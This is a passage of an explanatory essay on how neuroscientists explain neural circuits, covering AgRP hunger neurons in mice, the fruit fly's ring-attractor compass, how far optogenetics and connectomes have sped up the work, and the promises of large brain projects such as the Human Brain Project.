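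AgRP neurons release the fast inhibitory transmitter GABA and the peptides NPY and AgRP, all of which affect feeding. Many other neurons release GABA or NPY, but only these make AgRP, so geneticists can use the AgRP gene to target them without affecting neighbouring neurons.

Researchers had known since 1984 that NPY makes rats eat. In 1997 Ollmann and colleagues described AgRP, which has the same effect. It acts on the melanocortin receptors, which neighbouring cells called POMC neurons use to suppress appetite. In 1998 Hahn and colleagues found that the same arcuate neurons make both NPY and AgRP, and that hunger activates them.

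These discoveries suggested that AgRP neurons make an animal eat by cancelling the effect of the POMC neurons. In the first genetic tests, however, mice born without AgRP, or without both AgRP and NPY, showed no obvious change in how they ate, according to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*.

### Killing the cells, then switching them on

In 2005 several laboratories killed AgRP neurons in mice. Adult mice ate much less, and some starved to death, but mice that lost the cells soon after birth ate almost normally. *Action of Neurotransmitter* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2013) suggests that how quickly the cells died also mattered. A fast-acting toxin had severe effects, while a slower method had mild ones, probably because it gave the brain time to adapt. A laboratory that had tried only gene deletions, or had killed the cells only in newborn mice, might have concluded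 that AgRP neurons hardly mattered.

Six years later, in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used light to activate as few as 800 AgRP neurons in mice, which began to eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the researchers activated more cells, or activated them faster or for longer. In the same year, Michael Krashes and colleagues activated the neurons with a drug that acted on an engineered receptor. Their mice also worked hard to get food, and hungry mice ate less when the researchers inhibited the cells.

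Further experiments showed that AgRP neurons can cause eating without silencing the POMC neurons. In one experiment, described by Cansell and colleagues, researchers activated both types at once and the mice still ate. The 1997 discovery had led researchers to the right cells, but their explanation of how those cells work was incomplete.

In 2012 Atasoy and colleagues began to work out which of the cells' targets matter. Mice ate when the researchers activated AgRP axons in the paraventricular hypothalamus, a nearby region that receives many of these axons, but not when they activated the axons in the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the brainstem that handles taste and signals from the gut. The parabrachial nucleus also matters, though, because supplying the missing GABA there kept mice from starving after they lost their AgRP neurons. Cansell and colleagues suggest that the connection to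 the paraventricular hypothalamus drives a meal, while the connection to the parabrachial nucleus acts over a longer time and keeps that region from becoming overactive.

In 2013, J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported that each AgRP neuron sends its axon mainly to one target. Researchers could therefore activate the connections one at a time, and several were enough on their own to make a mouse eat. In 2014, Krashes and colleagues traced some of the inputs to AgRP neurons, including excitatory ones from the paraventricular hypothalamus and inhibitory ones from another nearby region.

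### Before the first bite

Researchers had studied AgRP neurons for nearly 20 years without recording their activity in a behaving animal. The cells lie deep in the brain and are mixed with POMC neurons, so researchers cannot tell which type an ordinary electrode is recording. Chen, Lin and colleagues solved this with calcium imaging in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015). They put a calcium-sensitive fluorescent protein only in the AgRP neurons and measured the cells' combined fluorescence through an optical fibre.

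The team, from Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, first injected mice with ghrelin. The signal rose by 71% within five minutes. Twenty minutes after the injection, the team put a pellet of ordinary food, or chow, in the cage, expecting the signal to decline gradually as the mice ate. Much of the rise disappeared within seconds. The researchers then repeated the test in ten mice that had gone without food overnight, and filmed them to find the moment of the first bite. On average, 96% of the drop happened before that bite. Each mouse showed the drop the first time it was tested, so the drop didn't depend on training.

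The table gives the average change in the signal when fasted mice encountered different things. The signal measures brightness, so a 37% drop does not mean that the neurons fired 37% fewer spikes.

| What the mice encountered | Change in the AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| A rubber stopper the size of a pellet | Up 5% |
| Chow | Down 37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Down 54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter they could see and smell but not reach | Down 39% after 2 minutes |
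| The smell of hidden peanut butter | Down 12% after 1 minute, back to normal within 8 |

Mice that had eaten as much as they liked showed no clear response to chow, but peanut butter still lowered their signal by 24%. When the researchers gave fasted mice chow and removed it after two minutes, the signal climbed back, though far more slowly than it had fallen.

AgRP neurons fire less when food appears, but they do not fall silent, although some accounts say they do. Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015), in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, recorded individual cells with electrodes and identified the AgRP neurons by their response to light. In hungry mice, firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the level in mice that had just eaten their fill. Firing also changed slowly, as the older theory predicted. In mice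 with free access to food, the neurons averaged 1.4 spikes per second in the morning, after the night's feeding, and 7.6 in the afternoon.

### A prediction of the meal

The finding that AgRP neurons' activity normally falls just before a meal made it hard to explain why activating them makes a mouse eat. Knight thought they mainly control the search for food. He told UCSF (2015) that drugs aimed at them might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the decision to take another bite.

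Chen and colleagues proposed that the neurons anticipate how much a meal will reduce their activity and make that reduction in advance. Suppose a fasted mouse's AgRP activity is 10 units and a meal of chow would bring it down to 4. When the mouse finds the chow, the activity drops to 4 immediately, and the mouse can stop searching. If someone takes the chow away, the prediction proves wrong and the activity goes back up. Peanut butter has more calories, so it produces a larger drop. This account fits the table well, including the short-lived effect of food that the mouse can only smell.

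The drop in AgRP neuron activity when food appears doesn't explain why the mouse then eats. A minority of the neurons may become more active, with the average hiding them. Chen and colleagues doubted this, partly because the signal also dropped in the axons that run to the paraventricular hypothalamus, where stimulation is especially effective at making mice eat. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues suggested instead that the remaining activity is enough to keep the animal eating. The other ideas were that eating relieves an unpleasant feeling, or that the neurons' effect continues after their firing has dropped.

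### An unpleasant drive

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley, Xu and colleagues from Scott Sternson's laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus tested whether AgRP neuron activity is unpleasant. They gave well-fed mice two flavours of calorie-free gel on separate occasions and activated the neurons while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. In hungry mice, the researchers inhibited the neurons during one flavour, and the mice came to like that flavour more.

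The researchers found the same pattern in tests without food. Hungry mice spent more time in a chamber where their AgRP neurons had been inhibited, but well-fed mice, whose neurons were already fairly inactive, did not. In another test, light activated the neurons whenever well-fed mice entered one side of a box, and over several sessions the mice began to avoid that side.

Betley and colleagues also trained mice to press a lever for food, and each pellet required more presses than the last. When they activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice, the animals at first pressed about as much as hungry mice. The light kept the neurons active however much the mice ate, so eating could not bring relief. By the fifteenth session, the stimulated mice pressed little more than they did without stimulation, while hungry mice pressed as much as ever. The stimulated mice still ate as much as before when food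 was free, so they had not lost their appetite.

The feeling cannot be very unpleasant, since the mice would not press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the stimulation off. In Knowable Magazine's *The neurons that make us feel hangry*, Sternson called it "mildly unpleasant" but thought it could still push a mouse to leave a safe nest and look for food. But if food relieves the feeling as soon as the mouse sees it, the mouse has little reason to eat. Chen and colleagues had suggested that the mouse learns from experience that the feeling returns if it doesn't eat.

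### Hunger after the firing stops

Knight's laboratory then tested whether the neurons have a lasting effect. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to activate AgRP neurons for an hour in well-fed mice with no food available. They then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food, even the first time it was offered.

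One minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off at about half an hour of stimulation. Delaying the food until 30 minutes after stimulation ended reduced eating only modestly. Stimulated mice also worked for food afterwards, pressing the lever that delivered it an average of 223 times, compared with 28 for a lever that delivered nothing.

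Chen and colleagues did not record from the neurons during this experiment, so they could not rule out that the neurons kept firing after the light went off. However, in earlier recordings by another group, 31 of 33 AgRP neurons returned to their usual rate as soon as the light stopped, and the other two did so within two minutes. The appearance of food should also have reduced any remaining activity.

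The researchers tried the same procedure with neurons that make mice drink. The mice licked at a water spout about 500 times while the light was on, but an hour of stimulation had no effect on how much they drank afterward. The thirst results alone would have given no reason to expect lasting hunger.

Chen and colleagues also got the opposite result to Betley's in a flavour test. Both laboratories used well-fed mice and calorie-free gels, but Chen's team activated the neurons for half an hour before the mice got one flavour, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. In a similar test with food pellets, one session of stimulation before the mice got the pellets made them overeat those pellets on later days without stimulation. The overeating stopped after the mice spent a night with the same pellets in their home cage.

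Mice pressed a lever to activate their own AgRP neurons if they had learned to do so with food present, and they kept pressing when the food was gone. Mice trained without food hardly pressed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the activity makes food more rewarding without being rewarding in itself, and that this effect lasts.

The two sets of experiments may conflict less than they seem to. A mouse that eats during stimulation gets no relief from the food, while a mouse that eats afterwards may get relief, extra enjoyment or both. AgRP activity could therefore be mildly unpleasant and still make later food more attractive, much as a person who is a little hungry might skip an afternoon snack to enjoy dinner more. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes when a hungry mouse eats without stimulation.

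### Tracing the effect to NPY

Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, asked which of the neurons' three chemicals carries the lasting signal. They used mice in which AgRP neurons could not release GABA, mice in which a blocked receptor made the AgRP peptide ineffective, and mice without NPY. They activated the neurons with light for 15 minutes, turned the light off, and then let the mice eat for an hour. The first two groups ate as much as normal littermates. The mice without NPY ate no more than they did without stimulation, even when the researchers activated the neurons for an hour.

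Varying the length of the stimulation and of the wait before food gave an estimate of the signal's speed. It rose in about four minutes and faded in about 47. If 47 minutes is the time constant of an exponential decay, the fraction of the signal left after t minutes is:

S = e^(−t/47)

After half an hour, 53% of the signal would remain, and after an hour, 28%. It would lose only 4% in two minutes, so a mouse should hardly notice a two-minute break in the stimulation. The researchers had in effect tested this too, by giving mice constant access to food and alternating two minutes with the light on and two minutes with it off for two hours. Normal mice ate as much with the light off as with it on, but mice without NPY ate only while it was on and stopped within seconds of its going off.

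NPY has other functions in the brain, and its absence from birth might have changed some other circuit. To check, the researchers used a virus to restore NPY only in the AgRP neurons, and the lasting hunger came back. NPY from these cells therefore very likely sustains the hunger.

It also explains why the earlier experiments had been misleading. Most had activated the neurons while the mice ate, although the neurons are naturally most active before the animal finds food. Strong activation during a meal partly made up for the loss of NPY, probably because the neurons released more GABA. Activation before the meal did not make up for the loss. Many researchers who had used only the older method therefore concluded that NPY and GABA do much the same job.

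Chen and colleagues found that mice without NPY still ate more over two hours if the researchers activated their AgRP neurons with a drug instead of light, but could not explain why. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions*, a later study, may help explain the result. It found that mice without NPY did not eat more in the first hour with either method, but caught up later. A two-hour total would include some of that later eating.

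A bigger difficulty is that mice born without NPY have fairly normal appetites and weights, although Liu and colleagues report that one strain ate less than usual after a fast. Either their brains have compensated or something else can also keep a mouse eating. The stimulation experiments show that NPY can sustain the drive to eat after a mouse finds food, but not how much ordinary eating depends on NPY. To find out, experimenters would probably have to remove it from adult AgRP neurons.

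Nobody has found where the hunger is stored in the meantime. The neurons that receive the NPY presumably stay in a changed state for tens of minutes, but at least three of the AgRP neurons' targets can each produce the effect on their own. The effect may therefore depend on several groups of cells, or on one group further along that all three targets can reach.

### More than the sight of food

The sight of food affects AgRP neurons only briefly. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) separated a fast, temporary response to sensory cues from a slower response to calories. Knowable Magazine describes the experiments by Amber Alhadeff and colleagues. When they gave mice an artificially sweetened gel without calories, AgRP activity fell at first, but less and less as the mice learned that the gel was not nourishing. A nutritious drink delivered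 straight into the stomach, which the mice could not see or taste, reduced the activity for longer. Alhadeff later found that fat in the gut affects the neurons through the vagus nerve, while glucose acts through nerves in the spinal cord.

The learning about the gel supports the view that the first drop is a prediction. So does a recent study, *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*. The researchers had developed a way to record AgRP neurons continuously for days, and they found that activity rises very soon after someone removes the food. Neuroscientists had assumed that fasting activates these cells gradually as the body uses up its reserves. The researchers also identified neurons in the paraventricular hypothalamus, marked by the gene *Sim2*, that connect to AgRP neurons and probably help activate them during a fast.

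Cold has a similar effect. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, researchers cooled the floor under a mouse from 30°C to 14°C within a minute and saw AgRP activity rise. A cold animal will need more food, so this rise too could be a forecast of that need. It could also be a direct response to the cold that happens to be useful, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

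Researchers can already use AgRP neurons to correct some problems in mice without knowing what the neurons' activity means. Mice with a running wheel and limited food sometimes develop a condition resembling anorexia, in which they eat less than they could and run too much. Ames Sutton Hickey of Temple University found that the activity of AgRP neurons in these mice did not fall properly after a meal. When she activated the neurons, the mice ate more meals and gained weight. She still does not know why the neurons respond abnormally.

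### Dating the milestones

Researchers reached the first milestone, posing the question, in 1997. They had known since the 1930s that the hypothalamus helps to control eating, but the discovery of AgRP let them ask how particular neurons do it. They identified the cells a year later. The causal test came in 2005, when killing the neurons stopped adult mice from eating. Experiments in 2011 confirmed the neurons' role by activating them, which made mice eat. Getting from the question to the causal test took eight years, much less time than for birdsong or dopamine.

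Mice ate when AgRP neurons were active and starved without them, and both results have held up. Between 2011 and 2015, anyone who accepted a causal test as understanding could have considered the neurons' role in hunger explained. But the results were equally consistent with neurons that drive each bite and with neurons that fire before eating and leave a lasting effect. Researchers could not tell which was right until they had recorded the neurons' natural activity and then imitated its timing.

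The wiring map is still incomplete. Researchers have mapped the main outputs of AgRP neurons since 2012 and some of the inputs since 2014, but they have not identified the cells that keep a mouse hungry after AgRP activity has dropped. They also don't know how the brain turns the sight of peanut butter into a drop of the right size. A model that explained the computation would have to calculate that drop from known connections, combine it with signals from the gut and the blood, and predict how much a mouse will eat. No such model exists, so the fifth milestone has not been reached as of 2026, 29 years after the question and 21 years after the causal test.

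## Whether optogenetics, mass recording and wiring maps have shortened the work

In 2005, Edward Boyden, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues reported that they could make mammalian neurons fire with light, using a protein from a green alga. Over the next two decades, neuroscientists also learned to record from thousands of neurons at once and to map the wiring of whole insect brains. These tools have made some steps much faster, especially finding out how cells connect. There is less evidence that they have shortened the total time it takes to explain a circuit, and the best example, research on the fruit fly's sense of direction, had unusual advantages.

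### Which steps got faster

Optogenetics mainly speeds up the causal test. When struck by light, the light-sensitive protein lets electric charge across a neuron's membrane, and the neuron fires or falls silent almost at once, depending on the protein. A lesion is permanent and a drug can last for hours, but an experimenter can turn a light on for one trial and off for the next in the same animal. The test of dopamine's role in learning depended on this control over timing, because the extra activity had to come just as the reward arrived.

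Mass recording lets researchers describe neural activity faster. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024) describes electrodes and microscopes that can follow thousands, if not millions, of neurons at once. At the old rate of two or three hundred cells a year, one researcher would have needed three to five years to record from 1,000 neurons, and even then would not have known which cells were active together.

Connectomics has sped up the mapping of neural wiring, and much of the gain comes from machine learning. People mapped the worm by following every fibre by hand. For the fruit fly, software aligns the electron microscope images, traces the fibres and detects the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The FlyWire project made the first map of a complete adult fly brain from images of more than 7,000 slices, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit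 fly’s brain*.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons in the FlyWire map and estimates that correcting the map took about 33 person-years. That is roughly 4,200 neurons per person-year. John White and Eileen Southgate needed 13 to 15 years to map the worm's 302 neurons, or roughly ten per person-year. The comparison overstates the gain because the fly figure leaves out the imaging and the years spent writing software, but those omissions can hardly account for a difference of several hundred times.

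Imaging has become faster too. The Scientist's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* reports that a map of the fly larva's much smaller brain took five years, including more than a year to photograph the slices. Newer microscopes can image a whole fly brain in weeks.

### A compass made of neurons

Rats have neurons, called head-direction cells, that could help them keep track of which way they are facing without sight. Each cell fires when the animal faces a particular way. In the mid-1990s, Bruce McNaughton's group and several other theorists proposed that these cells form a ring attractor.

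A ring model consists of a circle of neurons, each representing one direction. Neighbours excite one another, and neurons further apart inhibit one another. Activity therefore collects in one place, called a bump, and suppresses activity elsewhere on the ring. The bump persists in the dark because its neurons keep one another active. When the animal turns, signals about the movement shift the bump round the ring. The neurons do not have to sit in a circle in the brain, as long as their connections form one.

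In the fly, the neurons do sit in a circle. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found this in 2015. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball floating on air, surrounded by a screen that moved in response to its steps. Using calcium imaging, they watched neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure that they divided into 16 wedges. About five or six wedges were active at a time, and the active patch moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Singer, 2017) quotes James Knierim, who studies navigation in rats, as saying that the system looked "just like cartoon models" of a ring attractor.

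The recordings could not rule out that another circuit calculated the heading and these compass neurons copied it. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this with optogenetics in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). While a fly was in the dark, they used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and the original bump disappeared. When the laser went off, the artificial bump shrank to a natural size, then stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the neurons had been copying a heading from elsewhere, the original bump should have come back.

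The slow drift was also evidence against a simpler circuit in which the strongest group of neurons silences all the others. In that circuit, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant point. Gradual movement suggests that neighbouring neurons excite one another, as they do in a ring attractor.

Kim and colleagues then asked what form the inhibition takes. One possibility was a cosine rule, in which a neuron inhibits most strongly the neuron directly opposite. The other was uniform inhibition, in which every neuron outside the immediate neighbourhood gets the same amount. With invented strengths, the cosine rule for two neurons separated by an angle d might be:

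W = −2 + 4 × cos(d)

A positive W means that one neuron excites the other, and a negative W means that it inhibits it.

| Angle between the neurons | Cosine rule | Uniform inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 90° | −2 | −2 |
| 180° | −6 | −2 |

The theory had become precise enough for researchers to test two versions of it by comparing the laser power needed to move the bump different distances. Under the cosine rule, moving it to the opposite side of the ring should take more power than moving it a quarter of the way round, while under uniform inhibition both moves should take the same power. The researchers found no significant difference, which favoured uniform inhibition.

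### How the bump moves

The compass must also follow the fly's turns. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) found that a second group of cells, which Singer calls turning neurons, makes this possible. In another structure, the protocerebral bridge, these cells receive the heading from the compass neurons, and they send it back to the ring slightly shifted.

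1. The compass neurons pass the bump to turning neurons on both sides of the bridge.
2. The fly turns left, and the turning neurons on the left side fire more.
3. These neurons connect to the part of the ring just clockwise of the bump, so they excite the compass neurons there.
4. The bump moves clockwise. A turn to the right moves it the other way.

The bump moves in the opposite direction to the fly, much as a compass needle seems to swing when you turn the case. In ten flies, Turner-Evans and colleagues found that the difference in activity between the left and right turning neurons had an average correlation of 0.65 with how fast the fly was turning. They then used a mutation that blocks the turning neurons' output when the fly is warm, and showed that activity in the compass neurons depends on that output.

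Both 2017 experiments changed the compass, but the artificial bump did not noticeably change what the flies did. The fourth milestone, causal test passed, requires a change in behaviour. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, published in 2025, reports such a change and says the result confirms earlier work. Researchers briefly stimulated turning neurons with a chemical while a fly was walking in a steady direction. The bump jumped to a new position, and the fly usually turned soon afterwards in the direction that would bring it back, as expected if it was steering by the compass. In 40% of trials the bump returned to where it had started.

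Researchers mapped the wiring a little later. According to Heinze (2021), in *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*, a detailed atlas of the housefly's brain had shown where neurons run as early as 1976. But a light microscope shows only that the branches of two cells overlap, not whether a synapse joins them. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, mapped the synapses of the roughly 3,000 neurons in the region that contains the compass. The connections among the compass neurons and their partners resembled the theorists' ring.

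The mechanism was therefore clear within two years of the bump's discovery, and the wiring within six. The fifth milestone, computation explained, can reasonably be dated to 2021, when the wiring map supported a model that had already predicted experimental results. By comparison, the owl's sound-locating circuit may have taken as long as 20 years from the discovery of its cells. The fly looks slower if we count from the theory, because the wiring map came 26 years after McNaughton's 1995 proposal.

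### What the compass leaves open

Theorists had expected a ring attractor to need many neurons. With only a few, the bump should settle at certain favoured headings, drift towards one of them whenever the fly stops, and miss very slow turns. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these faults in flies walking in darkness and found that several flies had none of them.

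They then showed mathematically that a small ring can hold any heading if its connections have exactly the right strength. In a ring of six neurons whose connections follow a cosine rule, this works when the number multiplying the cosine is 12, 4 or 2.4. At 6 or 3, the bump slides towards favoured headings. A small ring is also easily upset by noise or slightly wrong strengths, which raises the question of how a fly keeps its synapses so well adjusted. The wiring map does not answer this, because all five of these rings have the same wiring diagram.

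The theory was also about rats, not flies. Noorman and colleagues report that recent recordings from mammals fit a ring attractor, but that nobody has yet been able to measure how head-direction cells connect to one another. The mammalian case is therefore still unresolved after 31 years, as of 2026. Researchers likewise confirmed Jeffress's theory of hearing in owls long before they could settle how mammals locate sounds. The explanation found in flies does seem to apply to some other insects. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* models the circuits in fruit flies and locusts, and in both models, stimulating the turning neurons on one side moved the bump round the ring.

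### Why this case was quick

Timothy Behrens, a computational neuroscientist at Oxford, thinks his field has made real progress on several systems, including the fly's compass, the grid cells that help rodents keep track of their position, and song learning in zebra finches. In an interview for *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience* (Mitchell, 2026), he suggested two reasons for these successes.

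One reason is that the problems have few dimensions. A heading is a single number between 0° and 360°, so a researcher can easily check whether the position of the bump matches the fly's direction. Recognising a face depends on many quantities, and researchers haven't agreed on which ones. The other reason is that the tasks are so basic that evolution may have built the solution into the wiring. If so, the circuit will be much the same in every fly, and researchers can get clues to what it does from its anatomy. Behrens and his interviewer, Kevin Mitchell, suspect that more of the brain is like this than most people think.

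If they are right, the new tools can do elsewhere what they did for the compass. But hunger, like the compass, is essential to survival, doesn't have to be learned, and seems to involve a single quantity, how much an animal wants to eat, yet researchers still cannot explain how AgRP neurons keep a mouse eating. They had no precise theory of hunger to test, as they did for the compass, and the lasting signal turned out to be a peptide that acts for tens of minutes, which is harder to follow than the compass's bump of activity on a ring.

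Researchers finish the easy circuits first, so the ones they have explained with new tools will tend to be easy. Larry Abbott of Columbia University told Singer that nature is "often kind of messy" compared with theorists' models, but that it was neat in the case of the compass.

### What the fly connectome has made possible

An earlier map, published in 2020, covered about 25,000 neurons in the centre of the fly's brain. Abbott told the Simons Foundation (2021) that the map had divided fly research into two epochs, before and after the connectome. FlyWire, published in October 2024, added the rest of the brain, including most of the visual system and the area that handles taste.

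The fly wiring map has made both cells and connections easier to find. BrainFacts' *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* reports that researchers sorted the neurons into 8,453 types, of which 4,581 were new. More than half of the types were therefore unknown before, so nobody could have chosen to study them. One researcher told Scientific American that "every one of those cell types is a question".

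A year after the FlyWire connectome was published, The Transmitter's *One year of FlyWire* asked nine neuroscientists what had changed. Anita Devineni of Emory University said that people used to spend a whole PhD tracing a circuit's anatomy before they could study its function, and that the tracing now takes "a few clicks". The change is clearest in research on taste. Biologists knew which cells on the fly's body detect different tastes but had spent decades looking for the brain circuits that receive their signals. With the connectome, laboratories could identify these circuits with a few lines of code.

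Sung Soo Kim, who led the laser experiments on the compass, now runs a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His group used FlyWire to trace how visual information reaches the compass neurons, predicted what certain cells along that route respond to, and is checking the predictions with calcium imaging. Another group found that local inhibitory neurons are critical for detecting attractive odours in a part of the smell system that has no visible layers or compartments. They said they could not have found that pattern of connections without the map.

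The map also lets fly researchers skip experiments. They control neurons using genetically modified strains, each of which targets a few types of cell. To find the neurons behind a behaviour, they used to test large collections of strains and see what the flies did. Now they can start from one neuron they know is involved, look up the neurons it connects to, and test only the strains that target those.

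Dorkenwald and colleagues used the wiring alone to study the ocelli, three small eyes on top of the fly's head. Biologists had guessed that these eyes help a tilted fly right itself, because tilting makes one side brighter than the other, but knew little about the circuits involved. The researchers traced the connections from the light-sensitive cells to the neurons that carry commands to the body, and proposed how the circuit might work. Like nearly all of these examples, it is still a proposal. With the connectome, laboratories got a wiring diagram and a list of good experiments in days or weeks, but the experiments themselves are taking as long as usual.

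### Steps that are still slow

Fly connectomes have some of the same gaps as the worm's. FlyWire includes only chemical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to show electrical ones. Software estimates which transmitter each neuron releases, and Dorkenwald and colleagues assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. A similar assumption was wrong for some pairs of neurons in the worm. Hulse and colleagues say their map does not show signalling by peptides, which are common in the region around the compass. Kim told The Transmitter that finding out whether a neuron mainly releases a peptide takes a lot of time, because it requires measuring which genes each cell uses.

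Even the list of synapses is incomplete. The software found about 130 million in the fly's brain, but could match the receiving end to an identified neuron in only 44.7% of cases. Most of the unmatched ends are on fine twigs that nobody has yet joined to a cell. The gap is less serious than it looks, because strong connections consist of many synapses and are unlikely to be missing altogether, but weak connections are less certain.

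Interventions have a different problem. Light makes them more precise, but their effects still spread beyond the chosen cells. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types in the compass region by stimulating one type with light and recording from the other. Hulse and colleagues point out that this method cannot easily separate direct connections from indirect ones. When the outcome is a behaviour, the effect may have passed through much of the brain. Silencing an area can also disturb a behaviour that the area does not control, by suddenly depriving other areas of their usual input.

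Software is likely to relieve some of these bottlenecks. Correcting the tracing is still the slowest part of making a connectome, according to The Transmitter's respondents and the panel in Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). One panellist, a research scientist at Google, said his team wanted to make data analysis "a non issue". Another described a way to detect 24 proteins in the same tissue while reconstructing the shapes of its neurons, which could help to show what each synapse does. Machine learning has already helped to analyse behaviour, for example by scoring hundreds of thousands of attempts at a finch's song.

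Software cannot speed up a finch's development. A young male practises his song for weeks, so an experiment on his learning takes about as long, and following up an unexpected result means waiting for another brood. Researchers also have to breed strains, perform surgery and train animals. As long as these steps take the same time, speeding up the rest has a limited effect.

These tools can save only a limited amount of time. In the invented case of the beetle that drops from its leaf when a bird's shadow passes, zoologists took 30 years to explain the circuit: 15 to find the cells, 5 to map the wiring, 3 to run the causal test and 7 to build a model that worked. An instant wiring map would have cut the total to 25 years, or to 23 if optogenetics had also shortened the causal test to one year. Larger savings would have to come from finding the cells and building the model. A connectome could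 well have shortened the search for the cells, but it would have helped less with the model, which needed a good idea and new experiments to test it.

Faster mapping may leave some questions unanswered. The Brain Inspired panel discussed a $100,000 prize for anyone who can read a nontrivial memory from a map of an animal's synapses. One panellist guessed that researchers would struggle to do this even with a connectome of a whole mouse brain. He thought birdsong was one of the easiest places to start, because theories about it make clear predictions, but he doubted that the synapses would be arranged as the leading theory predicts.

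### Before and after 2005

Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, writes that its tools have "accelerated the pace of discovery". He supports this with a long list of tools, maps and treatments, but does not compare how long discoveries took before and after the tools arrived. The time between identifying cells and passing a causal test allows a rough comparison, because optogenetics should have shortened that step most.

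| Circuit | Cells identified | Causal test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab and lobster stomach rhythm | 1974 | 1980 | 6 years |
| Dopamine and reward | By 1990 | 2013 | At least 23 years |
| AgRP neurons and hunger | 1998 | 2005 | 7 years |
| Fly compass | 2015 | 2017 | 2 years |
| Dopamine and singing errors | 2016 | 2018 | 2 years |

The first tests on the fly's compass itself were in 2017. If a test only counts when it changes the fly's behaviour, the gap is longer, but no more than ten years.

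The two recent cases have the shortest gaps, as one would expect if the tools had helped, but this is weak evidence. If nothing had changed since 2005, the two most recent of five cases would have the two shortest gaps one time in ten by chance. Chalfie and Sulston also worked fast without the new tools, explaining the worm's touch circuit in about four years.

The table is also biased towards short gaps because it can include only causal tests completed by 2026. For cells identified in 2015, the longest possible gap is 11 years. If testing some other cells discovered that year takes as long as it did for the dopamine neurons, the results will not appear until 2038. In both recent cases, researchers also began with a detailed theory, which they could use to work out which cells to stimulate and what should happen.

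Dopamine is the clearest case of a question held up by the lack of a tool, and even there the test came eight years after optogenetics became available. Researchers tested some other circuits without light, using toxins on AgRP neurons in 2005 and, later, heat and a chemical on the fly's turning neurons. In all these experiments, they used genetics to target one type of cell without affecting its neighbours, and that ability may have done more than optogenetics to shorten the wait for a causal test.

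None of this has yet improved the last step as much. Of the three circuits in the table whose causal tests came after 2005, only the fly's compass has reached the fifth milestone, although researchers have had optogenetics for more than 20 years.

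## What large brain projects promised and when they delivered

Since 2013, the European Union and the United States have spent billions on large projects meant to speed up brain research. To win the money, the projects' leaders had to say what they would deliver, often by a set date, so we can check whether they did. They often delivered the tools and maps they promised, sometimes late, but not the understanding. The best-known promise, a computer simulation of a human brain, is an exception because it would have been a tool, but nobody has delivered it.

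### A human brain in ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made that promise at least twice. He directed the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and aimed to reverse-engineer the mammalian brain. By 2009, the project could simulate parts of a rat's brain. At the TED conference in Oxford that year, Markram said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", and that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to give a talk, according to New Atlas' *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*. NZ Herald reported that the simulation contained tens of thousands of neurons at the time. A human brain has 86 billion, so even 86,000 would have been a millionth of that.

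Markram's ten years should have ended in 2019, but by then he had moved the deadline. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reports that on 23 January 2013, after a two-year contest, the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of two grants of about a billion euros. Many neuroscientists were already loudly objecting to the idea. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that Markram said in the project's first year that it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade, which made the new deadline 2023.

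The grant proposal was more cautious than the project's public promises. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, quote its aim as building a computing infrastructure for researchers around the world and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". This aim had no deadline, and a machine could have the brain's capabilities without simulating every cell. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

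### The protest and the change of aims

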